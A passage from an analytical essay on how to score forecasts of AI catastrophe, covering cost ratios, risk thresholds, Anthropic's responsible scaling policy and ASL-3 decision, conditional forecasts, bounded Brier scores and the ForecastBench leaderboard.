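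AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another way to get a price. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high yield but lose money if a disaster defined in advance occurs. Suppose a one-year bond pays 4 percentage points more than a safe one and becomes worthless if the disaster occurs. Investors then probably put the chance below about 4%, since part of the extra yield compensates them for taking the risk. The price therefore helps estimate the probability of the disaster but not its cost to society, because investors in a $500 million bond lose $500 million whether the disaster does $1 billion or $10 trillion of damage.

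### Who bears the costs

Even if everyone agreed on the size of a catastrophe, the developer paying for the safeguard would bear only part of it. Here are three cost ratios for the same $50 million safeguard:

| Losses included | Loss averted | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A fine | $20 million | 250% |
| The fine and the developer's lost business | $200 million | 25% |
| Harm to everyone | $10 billion | 0.5% |

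Legislators chose the statutory fine as a penalty, so using it as the loss from a catastrophe would make a forecast of the catastrophe seem almost worthless. A developer that expected to lose only the fine would never build the safeguard, even if it was certain the catastrophe would happen.

Changing whose losses count can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In the earlier example, both forecasters were calibrated, but A ruled out half of the capability thresholds, while B picked out the ten that models were most likely to cross. At the developer's cost ratio of 25%, acting on B's forecasts costs 35% less than acting on A's, so the developer should hire B. For a regulator responsible for everyone's losses, the ratio is 0.5% and acting on A's forecasts costs half as much as acting on B's, so the regulator should hire A.

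Making developers liable for all the harm they cause would bring their ratio closer to the regulator's. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability can't make it bear a $10 trillion loss.

The cost of protecting also falls on several groups. If a safeguard blocks legitimate biology research, scientists and patients bear some of the cost. A regulator that counts only the developer's costs will set the cost ratio too low.

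According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would let the US government ask a judge to block a model that could do at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. If the drafters consider those harms equally bad, each death or serious injury counts as $20 million. The bill still gives no cost ratio, because it states neither a minimum probability of harm nor a cost of blocking the model. Its figures also come from a company that the law would regulate.

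### Limits on acceptable risk

Other industries often set limits on risk without stating every cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. American aviation authorities, for example, require that failures preventing safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million.

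Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing the same for AI. A risk threshold directly concerns harm, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. Regulators could apply the same limit to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies don't spend heavily on one and neglect the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

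They think the main objection to a fixed limit is that risk estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know more about their models while governments know more about possible attackers. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone must still decide how to weigh deaths against scientific progress, or present people against future generations.

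Other industries' experience suggests how hard that decision is. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. At $10 million a death, 1,000 deaths are a $10 billion loss, so preventing an accident with a yearly chance of one in a million would be worth only $10,000 a year, and preventing one with a yearly chance of one in 100 billion would be worth 10 cents. Either these regulators consider mass deaths far worse than $10 million a death, or their limits aren't based on such a trade-off. Treating the limits as cost ratios would be a mistake.

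To discourage low estimates, companies could divide a biological attack into steps, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and have different assessors estimate each one. This would also make the forecasts easier to test, because each step is much more likely than the whole attack. If each of five steps has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance. But small errors multiply, so if the true chance of each step is 20%, the attack is 32 times as likely as estimated.

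Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. They would give risk thresholds a bigger role if risk estimates improved, but estimating risk is still a research problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how to decide what risk is acceptable among the field's unsolved problems, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) presents an agenda of open questions drawn up after a workshop with 22 experts.

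### Forecasts with no rule for acting on them

A forecast can be relevant to a decision without determining it. The European code calls for estimates of crossing dates but doesn't tie any action to them. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions, but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves a scorer with no fixed rule for turning a probability into an action.

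Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also leaves room for judgement. The company must regularly publish a report on the risks of its models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The policy sets no probability of catastrophe above which the company must stop.

Outsiders often can't find out how a forecast affected a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its work has informed AI companies' policies on more capable models and has reached senior US national-security officials, but that it can't publish many of the details. It also expects forecasts to affect public debate and people's careers, where there is no single decision to score.

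A scorer can still invent a rule for acting on forecasts and calculate what following it would have cost, as researchers did when they divided a hypothetical supply of medical resources among American states. This is a fair way to compare forecasts if the rule resembles a choice people actually face, but it doesn't show that the forecasts saved anyone money. A different rule might also rank the same forecasters differently.

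### Rivals, timing and choices that cannot be undone

A developer's cost ratio also depends on what its competitors do. Suppose two developers are about to release equally capable models, and misuse of this capability would cause a $5 billion loss. Each developer can add a safeguard for $50 million. If the other developer adds one too, attackers have nowhere else to go, and the safeguard prevents 90% of the loss. If the other doesn't, most attackers switch models, and it prevents only 10%:

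| | Competitor protects | Competitor does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averted by the safeguard | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost ratio | 1.1% | 10% |

If both developers believe a forecast of 5%, each should protect if it expects the other to, and otherwise wait. The same forecast can therefore lead to two stable outcomes, one where both protect and one where both wait. A scorer also has to forecast the competitor's decision to calculate either developer's cost ratio.

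Anthropic's policy now takes into account this dependence on what other developers do. In an earlier version, the company committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever others did. In the current one, it argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to delay a highly capable model if necessary when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make its own contribution to the risk small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

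Critics disagree about whether this is an improvement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic is basically giving up hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. The two-developer example supports both concerns. A promise to protect whatever others do can be expensive and achieve little, but a developer that waits for others gives them a reason to wait as well. Koessler and colleagues similarly warn that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

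Timing changes the costs too. The protect-or-wait table leaves out the option of learning more before deciding. Suppose a developer can delay a release to test for a dangerous capability, at a cost of $30 million. The test is conclusive, and the developer then adds a $50 million safeguard only if the model needs it. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

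| Option | If the developer can't undo the release | If it can stop the harm after a tenth of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1,000p | 150p |
| Test first | 30 + 50p | 30 + 50p |
| Add the safeguard now | 50 | 50 |

In the last column, a dangerous release costs $100 million in damage plus $50 million for the safeguard. A developer that can't undo a release should release immediately if p is below about 3%, test first if p is between 3% and 40%, and add the safeguard immediately if p is higher. A developer that can stop the harm early should release immediately if p is below 30%. At a forecast of 10%, a developer should therefore test first if the model's weights will be free to download, since nobody can recall the copies, but release immediately if it can withdraw the model from its own servers.

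Keeping options open is a reason to adopt some policies even when nobody can state the loss. LawAI argues for "radical optionality", a strategy of preserving democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about highly advanced AI later. It recommends aggressively adopting policies that would improve safety without imposing significant costs on innovation. If such a policy costs very little, the cost ratio is low for any large loss, so the exact loss hardly matters. The argument is less helpful for expensive safeguards.

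### What a developer's choices reveal

Developers' actions may reveal costs that they don't state. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include programs that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections.

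The threshold concerned a model's ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

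Suppose Anthropic was minimizing expected cost and privately gave a probability p that the model was dangerous enough to need the protections. Activating them then implies

p ≥ C/(eL), or eL ≥ C/p,

where C is the cost of the protections and eL is the loss they would prevent. If C was $50 million and p was 10%, Anthropic acted as though the protections would prevent a loss of at least $500 million. The same action would have made sense if the loss was $5 trillion. Anthropic's stated reasons include neither C nor p, so even the lower limit on the loss is unknown.

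An earlier decision gives a lower bound on Anthropic's cost ratio. Anthropic released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, without ASL-3 protections because it judged the model to be sufficiently far below the threshold. If the costs hadn't changed, the ratio was above the probability Anthropic gave for that model and no higher than the probability it gave for Claude Opus 4. An outsider who knew both probabilities could place the ratio within that range.

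Even that range might not reflect the harm Anthropic hoped to prevent. Anthropic said it acted early to be ready before it had to use the protections and to start improving them through experience. Both are benefits even if the model was harmless. Activating the protections was also less of a commitment because Anthropic could remove them later. Its policy at the time required the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so it may have been following this rule without comparing the costs again.

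For a yes-or-no event, the econometricians Lieli and Stinchcombe show that an outsider can learn at most the cost ratio from a forecaster's choices, not the dollar amounts. To find the ratio exactly, the outsider must know the probabilities behind the choices and see choices made at probabilities arbitrarily close to the forecaster's cutoff between yes and no, on both sides. The method also assumes that the forecaster minimizes expected loss and that the loss function stays the same.

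If the probabilities are private, the outsider can still calculate limits. Let r be the share of cases in which the event happens and Q the share in which the decider protects. Assume that the private probabilities are correct on average. The decider protects only when the probability is at least c, so these cases alone contribute at least cQ to the event rate. In the other cases the probability is below c, so the total rate can't exceed Q + c(1 − Q). Rearranging gives

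(r − Q)/(1 − Q) ≤ c ≤ r/Q.

Suppose a developer protects against 40% of possible biological threats, and 10% of all possible biological threats prove real. Its cost ratio is then at most 25%. If it protects against 15% of possible cyber threats and 30% of them all prove real, its ratio is at least 18%. If its costs are the same in both areas, the ratio lies between 18% and 25%. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but finding it requires a long record of similar decisions with known outcomes. With only the ASL-3 activation, Q is 1, so the upper limit is just the unknown probability r.

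Readiness dates are harder to interpret because there are many possible outcomes. Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that, with enough varied decisions, an outsider can identify almost any continuous loss function, apart from its scale and terms that don't affect the decision. The exceptions are rare mathematically but include the linear losses used earlier for safeguards that are too early or too late. If a developer always plans for the 10% quantile, an outsider can infer that it treats being late as nine times as bad as being early, on some time scale. The outsider can't tell from those choices whether a month's delay is as bad in 2027 as in 2035.

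An outsider who assumes a particular form for the loss needs less evidence. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann chose a family of loss functions and found the member that makes the observed forecasts rational. When they applied this method to budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, they found that allowing for asymmetric losses could significantly change the results of rationality tests.

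With linear costs, the cost of lateness relative to earliness can be estimated from how often events arrive before the forecast date. If four of 20 crossings come before a developer's readiness dates, the best estimate is that the developer is using a 20% quantile and considers lateness four times as costly as earliness, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 16 times. The method can't distinguish a developer that dislikes being late from one that mistakenly expects early crossings. The estimate also reflects only the developer's own trade-off, which may leave out most of the harm to everyone else.

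### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A safeguard against biological attacks is supposed to prevent them, whereas covering trees doesn't prevent a frost. If the safeguard works, the attack that would have proved the warning right never happens. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and describes the size of the risk as "something we could change with our actions".

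This can make a good forecaster look worse than a bad one. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of happening without a safeguard and a 2% chance with one. One forecaster says 20%, and another says 1%. Their expected Brier scores depend on whether anyone heeds the warning:

| | Forecaster who says 20% | Forecaster who says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds the safeguard | 0.160 | 0.196 |
| Someone adds the safeguard | 0.052 | 0.020 |

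The forecaster who correctly puts the danger at 20% scores better than the complacent forecaster if everyone ignores the warning, but worse if someone acts on it.

Asking forecasters to allow for the decider's response doesn't always help, because sometimes no forecast can be correct once the decider has responded to it. Suppose the decider adds the safeguard whenever the forecast is at least 5%, and the safeguard lowers the true chance from 20% to 2%. Any forecast of at least 5% is then too high, because the true chance falls to 2%, and any forecast below 5% is too low, because the true chance stays at 20%.

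A related problem with decision-based scores is that, after the developer adds the safeguard and no attack occurs, a scorer can't tell whether the safeguard prevented an attack or nobody would have attacked anyway. The regret is zero in the first case and the full cost of the safeguard in the second. A scorer who counts every year without an attack as a false alarm will penalize warnings that helped prevent one.

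Forecasting a different event can reduce the problem. A forecast that a model will cross a capability threshold is easier to score than a forecast of attacks, because protections against misuse don't stop the model from having a dangerous ability. The forecast can still change the outcome, since a developer that takes it seriously may delay training the model. Records of blocked attempts can also help. Anthropic monitors conversations for attempts to get around its protections, and a sharp rise in such attempts would be some evidence that a warning was right. But most people who try to get around a safeguard aren't about to carry out an attack, so the number of blocked requests is a poor estimate of the number of attacks prevented.

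### Forecasts for each possible action

A decision-maker needs two forecasts: the probability of harm with the safeguard and the probability without it. Forecasting sites can collect these conditional forecasts, but the difference between them isn't necessarily the safeguard's effect.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 about a pause on training advanced models, enacted by US law before the end of 2026. The model forecast a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if the pause happened, and an 8% chance if it didn't. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of happening, almost always after some shock that would itself make a disaster likely, so the higher forecast didn't mean that pausing causes disasters.

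An invented set of 1,000 possible futures has the same pattern:

| | Futures with a pause | Disaster risk with a pause | Futures without a pause | Disaster risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a shock | 12 | 80% | 8 | 90% |
| No shock | 3 | 4% | 977 | 7% |

The pause lowers the risk whether or not there is a shock. The overall risk would be 8.7% if none of the 1,000 futures had a pause and 5.5% if all of them did. Yet a disaster follows in 65% of the futures with a pause and 8% of those without one. A forecaster who reported 65% and 8% would be perfectly accurate, but a senator who took the difference as the effect of a pause would vote the wrong way. A better accuracy score can't correct this mistake, because the senator has misread accurate forecasts.

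FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, proposes four conditions under which people can read such forecasts as estimates of a decision's effects. One specific person must be making the decision and must supply the relevant context, and the decision must be soon and hard to reverse. A grant to a charity usually meets all four conditions, but a vote in Congress fails the first. A developer's decision to add a safeguard may meet the first three, but Anthropic's decision to add its ASL-3 protections fails the fourth because it could remove them. The conditions seem reasonable as rules of thumb. FutureSearch supports them with its experience and its system's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than comparing the forecasts with measured effects, such as those from randomized trials.

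Paying forecasters for conditional forecasts creates another difficulty, because the decider takes only one action and can score only the forecast for that action. Even a score that is proper for ordinary forecasts can then reward a forecaster for talking the decider out of a good safeguard. Suppose a forecaster believes that an attack has a 95% chance without a safeguard and a 40% chance with it. If the forecaster reports honestly, the decider adds the safeguard, and the expected Brier score is 0.24, since a 40% event is hard to predict. The forecaster can get a better expected score, 0.05, by claiming that the chance is 95% either way. The decider then doesn't add the safeguard, so only the honest 95% forecast is scored and the false one is never tested.

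Decision scoring rules try to remove this incentive. In one version, the decider gives every action some chance of happening, whatever the forecasts, and divides the score by the chance of the action taken. If action a has probability πₐ and its forecast has an expected score of Sₐ, the forecaster expects

Σ πₐ × (Sₐ/πₐ) = Σ Sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the decision and does best by reporting honestly about every action. The randomization also makes pauses independent of shocks, so the difference between the forecasts reflects the effect of the pause itself.

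Randomizing decisions means that the decider must sometimes deliberately take the worse action. With the forecasts above, if the safeguard costs $50 million and the loss is $1 billion, leaving the safeguard off at random in 1% of cases costs an average of $5 million per decision. If the loss is $10 trillion, the average is about $55 billion. Few regulators would leave the public exposed to a likely catastrophe to score a forecaster.

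The decider could instead pay the forecaster less when the decision leads to a larger loss. This would give the forecaster a reason to recommend the best action, but not to report exact probabilities, because any forecasts that led to the same action would earn the same pay. The decider would not need to randomize, but would have to quantify the loss before agreeing on the payment.

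## Scoring with a range of costs, and the case for one general score

A regulator may be unsure whether its cost ratio is 3% or 8% but confident that it is below 10%, and that can be enough to choose a forecaster. Forecaster A ruled out half of 100 capability thresholds, while B picked out the ten that models were most likely to cross. Acting on A's forecasts costs less at every ratio below 10%, so this regulator should hire A whatever its exact ratio is.

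Most comparisons are less clear-cut, because dozens of forecasters may compete and their order may change several times within the plausible range of cost ratios. To rank them all, an evaluator then needs a single number for each forecaster. One option is a bounded-threshold score, which averages loss over only that range.

### Averaging over the plausible ratios

The ordinary Brier score averages regret over all ratios from 0 to 100%, so nine-tenths of its weight falls above 10%. Flores and colleagues show how to restrict the average to ratios between a and b. The evaluator raises every forecast below a to a, lowers every forecast above b to b, and does the same to the outcomes of 0 and 1. After this clipping,

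average regret = [Brier score of clipped forecasts − Brier score of clipped outcomes] / [2(b − a)].

The theorem in the paper leaves out the 2, but the proof includes it.

For ratios between 1% and 10%, clipping raises A's forecasts of 0% to 1% and lowers those of 20% to 10%. Over the 100 thresholds, the squared errors of the clipped forecasts add up to 8.505, compared with 8.109 for the outcomes clipped the same way. Dividing the difference, 0.396, by 0.18 gives a total regret of 2.2L. Protecting against only the ten real crossings would cost 0.55L on average, which brings A's expense to 2.75L, compared with 3.96L for B. For ratios between 10% and 50%, B has the lower expense, at 7.0L compared with 9.4L for A.

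Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper. Over the range from 1% to 10%, forecasts of 10% and 60% score the same, because every user in the range would protect at either. A sponsor who wants exact probabilities for other users can add a small share of the ordinary Brier score. A mixture of 90% bounded score and 10% Brier score is strictly proper, because misreporting can't improve the expected bounded score and always worsens the expected Brier score.

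Restricting the range can reverse a ranking on real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above some threshold, but they disagree about whether it should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four statistical models, one of which they had adjusted to do well near 2%. That model had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.042 compared with 0.026 for the other three. But its regret, averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, was 18% lower than theirs. This second ranking held when the researchers moved the ends of the range moderately.

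### The medical critique of the Brier score

Medical statisticians often use decision curve analysis, which plots a test's net benefit at each treatment threshold. Net benefit is the share of patients doctors treat correctly minus c/(1 − c) times the share they treat needlessly. At a cost ratio of 5%, 19 needless treatments cancel out one correct one. Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the disease rate minus regret/(1 − c), so at any single cost ratio it ranks tests in the same order as regret.

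In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected that the Brier score averages over cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation, in which a fifth of patients have the disease. Higher net benefit is better, and lower Brier scores are better:

| Test or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Bounded Brier score, 5% to 20% |
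|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The figures fit a sensitive test that catches 95% of sick patients but also flags half of the healthy ones. The ordinary Brier score ranks this test below treating nobody, even though treating nobody would be absurd when the disease is far more harmful than its treatment. The bounded score ranks the sensitive test first and treating nobody last. Flores and colleagues therefore accept the objection to averaging over every ratio, but answer that a Brier score can be averaged over just the ratios clinicians find plausible.

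The bounded score depends on more than net benefit at 5%. Treating everyone does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%, so it scores lower than the specific test on the bounded score. That seems right if some patients have a cost ratio near 20%, but if none do, the range is too wide.

Net benefit itself can be averaged over the range, but the result is harder to interpret. Net benefit treats every patient as gaining the same amount from a correct treatment, after subtracting the burden of being treated, although patients who find the side effects worse should gain less. The bounded Brier score allows for this difference by keeping the harm of a missed case fixed and letting the burden of treatment vary.

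### When no forecaster wins throughout

Suppose the regulator can say only that its cost ratio is between 2% and 20%. A's and B's costs cross at 10%, inside this range, so the method of comparison matters:

| Method | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance within the range | Cheaper below 10% | Cheaper above 10% | None |
| Average expense, even spread of c | 5.50L | 4.95L | B |
| Average expense, even spread of log-odds of c | 4.05L | 4.40L | A |
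| Greatest extra cost of picking this forecaster | 4.00L | 2.22L | B |

The dominance check finds no winner here, but it shows that the forecasters' scores cross at a ratio of 10%. The regulator then has to judge only whether its own ratio is above or below 10%, which is easier than estimating it. Evaluators can restrict the check to the losses that matter to them, as Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017) did in *Murphy Diagrams* for forecasts of banks' worst losses. Their statistical test starts by assuming dominance and looks for a point at which the supposedly inferior forecaster does significantly better, correcting for the many points checked. With few events, such a test can easily fail to reject dominance in either direction, so a failure to reject isn't proof of dominance.

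Putting a probability distribution on the cost ratio produces a winner unless there is an exact tie, but the choice of distribution can determine who wins. Some statisticians have proposed bell-shaped distributions, peaking at 50% or at the ratio an expert considers most likely. Flores and colleagues object that experts find it hard to say how wide such a distribution should be, and recommend an even spread between two plausible limits as the least structured choice. The winner can still depend on the scale used. In the table, an even spread of ratios favors B, while an even spread of log-odds gives more weight to low ratios and favors A.

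The averages in the table also assume that the loss L is known and only the cost of protecting, C, is uncertain. For AI catastrophes, it is often more accurate to treat C as known and L as uncertain. If C is fixed and L varies, with the ratio C/L still spread evenly from 2% to 20%, acting on A's forecasts costs 50C on average and acting on B's costs 56C, so A's forecasts are better. A low ratio now means a larger catastrophe instead of cheaper protection, which increases the loss from B's missed crossings. Flores and colleagues list a constant loss from missed cases among the assumptions behind their averages, and an evaluator of AI forecasts should check that assumption before using them.

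The last row compares the most the regulator could lose by picking the wrong forecaster, which requires no probabilities. A's largest regret is 4L, at a ratio of 20%, where A costs 10L and B costs 6L. B's is 2.22L, at a ratio of 4.44%, where B costs 4.44L and A costs 2.22L. Minimizing the largest regret therefore favors B. However, a single extreme ratio can determine the choice under this rule. If the regulator lowered the top of its range from 20% to 15%, A's largest regret would fall to 2L and the rule would favor A. The unit matters here as well. With the safeguard's price fixed, the largest regrets are 20C for A and 50C for B, so the rule again favors A.

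### Why use one general score

A supporter of general scores could cite this table in their favor. Even though the regulator has narrowed its cost ratio to a tenfold range, the choice of forecaster still depends on technical decisions that few officials would want to defend in public. The Brier score avoids that dispute by using the same rule for everyone.

Forecasts also have many users. In *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988), Fildes and Makridakis asked whether forecasters should fit a model with the same loss function that others will use to judge it. They concluded that this is impractical because any one forecast has many uses, and they saw little evidence that it would change how forecasting methods compare. Their first point also applies to AI, since a developer, an insurer and a regulator may all read the same estimate of a crossing date, and no single cost ratio suits all three.

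Researchers need a shared score to compare results, for example to tell whether this year's models forecast better than last year's. Forecasters also benefit from knowing what they are aiming for. If every sponsor used its own costs, a forecaster could have 20 scores that nobody could combine, and a newcomer would have no simple way to show their skill.

A score over a narrow range of costs also depends on few events. At a cost ratio of 5%, acting on B's forecasts costs 2L more than acting on A's, but B would have tied with A if two of the four crossings that B's user missed had not occurred. A and B lead to different actions on only 40 of the 100 thresholds, assuming that the ten that B rated likeliest are among the 50 to which A gave 20%. Outcomes on the other 60 don't affect which of them is better for this user.

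Perhaps the most serious problem is that a sponsor can choose the costs after seeing the results. A company can claim that its cost ratio was 5% all along if it prefers A, or 30% if it prefers B. Both figures are plausible, and no outsider can check them. The temptation grows with the number of forecasters. In the artificial data on ten forecasters and 21 world events, five different people had the lowest loss at some cost ratio, so a sponsor free to choose the ratio could have made any of them the winner.

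### How well the case holds up

The Brier score's equal weights are also a judgment about costs, since ratios between 80% and 90% count as much as those between 1% and 11%. Few people who worry about dangerous AI capabilities would choose those weights. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) argue that evaluators should choose a proper score whose weights suit the thresholds of the forecast's users. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which also serves a large and varied public.

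The argument about few events is weaker than it looks, because general scores can be fragile too. B's lead on the Brier score would disappear if three of the six crossings that B had rated at 60% had not happened. The statistical power of the two comparisons is also similar:

| Measure | Difference over 100 thresholds | Standard error | Thresholds needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense at c = 5% | 2.0L in A's favor | 1.9L | About 350 |
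| Brier score, summed | 1.8 in B's favor | 1.5 | About 260 |

The last column gives the number of independent thresholds at which a difference of the same average size would reach 1.96 standard errors. The general score needs about a quarter fewer, which is useful but hardly decisive when the real number of thresholds may be 10 or 20. A developer with a cost ratio of 5% also gains little from a more precise estimate of which forecaster is better for people with other cost ratios.

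Averaging over the range from 1% to 10% doesn't solve the problem either. A's average advantage is 1.2L with a standard error of 1.2L, so it is no clearer than at 5% alone. Most of the evidence still comes from the same four missed crossings.

The second finding of *Forecasting and loss functions* is awkward for general scores. In a well-known forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, good performance on mean squared error came solely from a small number of series, because errors on large quantities outweighed the rest. Everyone was scored the same way, but the score hardly reflected forecasting in general. The Brier score doesn't have this problem of scale, because probabilities all lie between 0 and 1, but a score based on squared errors in incident counts would.

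Announcing the loss function in advance, as Patton advises, removes most of the opportunity for manipulation. For a bounded score, the sponsor should announce the range, the weights within it, whether the price of protection or the loss is fixed, and what happens if no forecaster wins across the whole range. A sponsor can still choose costs that favor a forecaster whose habits it knows, for example by picking a low ratio to suit someone who tends to give high probabilities. An independent body could set the range to prevent this. If the costs really change later, perhaps because a safeguard becomes much cheaper, the sponsor can publish the results under both sets of costs.

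A sponsor who needs one score for many users can choose it by asking which mistakes those users would prefer. Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how the Australian bureau did this for its temperature forecasts. Staff believed that the public would prefer five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C, and would prefer an error of 9 °C followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C. Absolute error gets the first preference wrong, and squared error gets the second wrong. The bureau chose Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, because it matches both preferences.

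The same method could work for crossing dates. An agency might ask its users whether one forecast that is two years late is worse than four that are six months late. The bureau decided not to consider scores that treat overestimates and underestimates differently. That is reasonable for a daily maximum temperature but would be a poor starting point for a dangerous capability.

Publishing every forecast with its date and outcome largely answers the objection that different users face different costs. Each user can then calculate a ranking based on their own costs, while a general score still provides a common comparison. This works only if forecasters give a full probability distribution over dates instead of a single date.

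### What ForecastBench scores

ForecastBench, the best-known leaderboard for AI forecasters, uses a general score. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the other half from databases of things such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts.

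The basic measure is the Brier score, adjusted for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code, describes the rules as of August 2026. The adjusted score on a market question is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so it is negative when the forecaster did better than the price. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.100 for the price, for an adjusted score of −0.017. The overall result is a simple average of the market and database scores, so each of those 57 questions counts about nine times as much as each of the superforecasters' 521 database questions.

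Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a Brier Index in place of the Brier score:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because people find squared probabilities hard to understand. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. They first stated that the index was strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader pointed out that the index for a single question depends on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, so it isn't proper. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking, since the benchmark averages the scores before taking the square root. The incentive to exaggerate forecasts also becomes small when a forecaster answers many questions.

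The index is less suitable for following progress. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, but their published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Dominus traces the fall to the benchmark's practice of adding back the average difficulty of all the market questions when it converts adjusted scores into an index. Newer questions had raised that average. Using the same score therefore doesn't guarantee comparable numbers if the reference changes.

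Even this much data often can't separate the best forecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported in July 2026 that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price that forecasters were given with each question. After correction for the number of comparisons, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The same problem arises in the smaller tournament that Wilson describes, where the professionals led the AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, while a lead of 11.3 points had been significant in an earlier season. If general scores can't reliably separate the top forecasters, a score for a narrow range of costs will often be no better at it.

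ForecastBench's score doesn't depend on a user's costs. If a forecaster says 8% for an event with a 2% chance, the expected Brier score rises by only 0.0036, the same as for saying 56% when the chance is 50%. For a user with a cost ratio of 5%, the first mistake leads to needless protection and costs an average of 0.03L, while the second doesn't affect the decision. Such cases are common because about half of the benchmark's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

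Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark uses only yes-or-no questions, while many decision-makers need a distribution, and that it doesn't test how well forecasters update their views. Good Judgment sells the work of superforecasters, so it has an interest in stressing what AI systems haven't shown. But the limitation matters for readiness dates and staffing levels, which call for quantiles. In July the institute announced plans to add quantile questions and a new round of superforecasts in the fall of 2026. Conditional forecasts are another gap, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them first among the remaining tests for AI forecasters.

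ForecastBench publishes its forecasts, and Dominus analyzed 423,396 of them on resolved market questions. Anyone could use the same files to calculate bounded scores for cost ratios between 1% and 10% and see whether the order of the leading systems changes. That would be a much larger test than any set of capability thresholds allows, although skill at forecasting elections or share prices may not carry over to forecasting dangerous AI.
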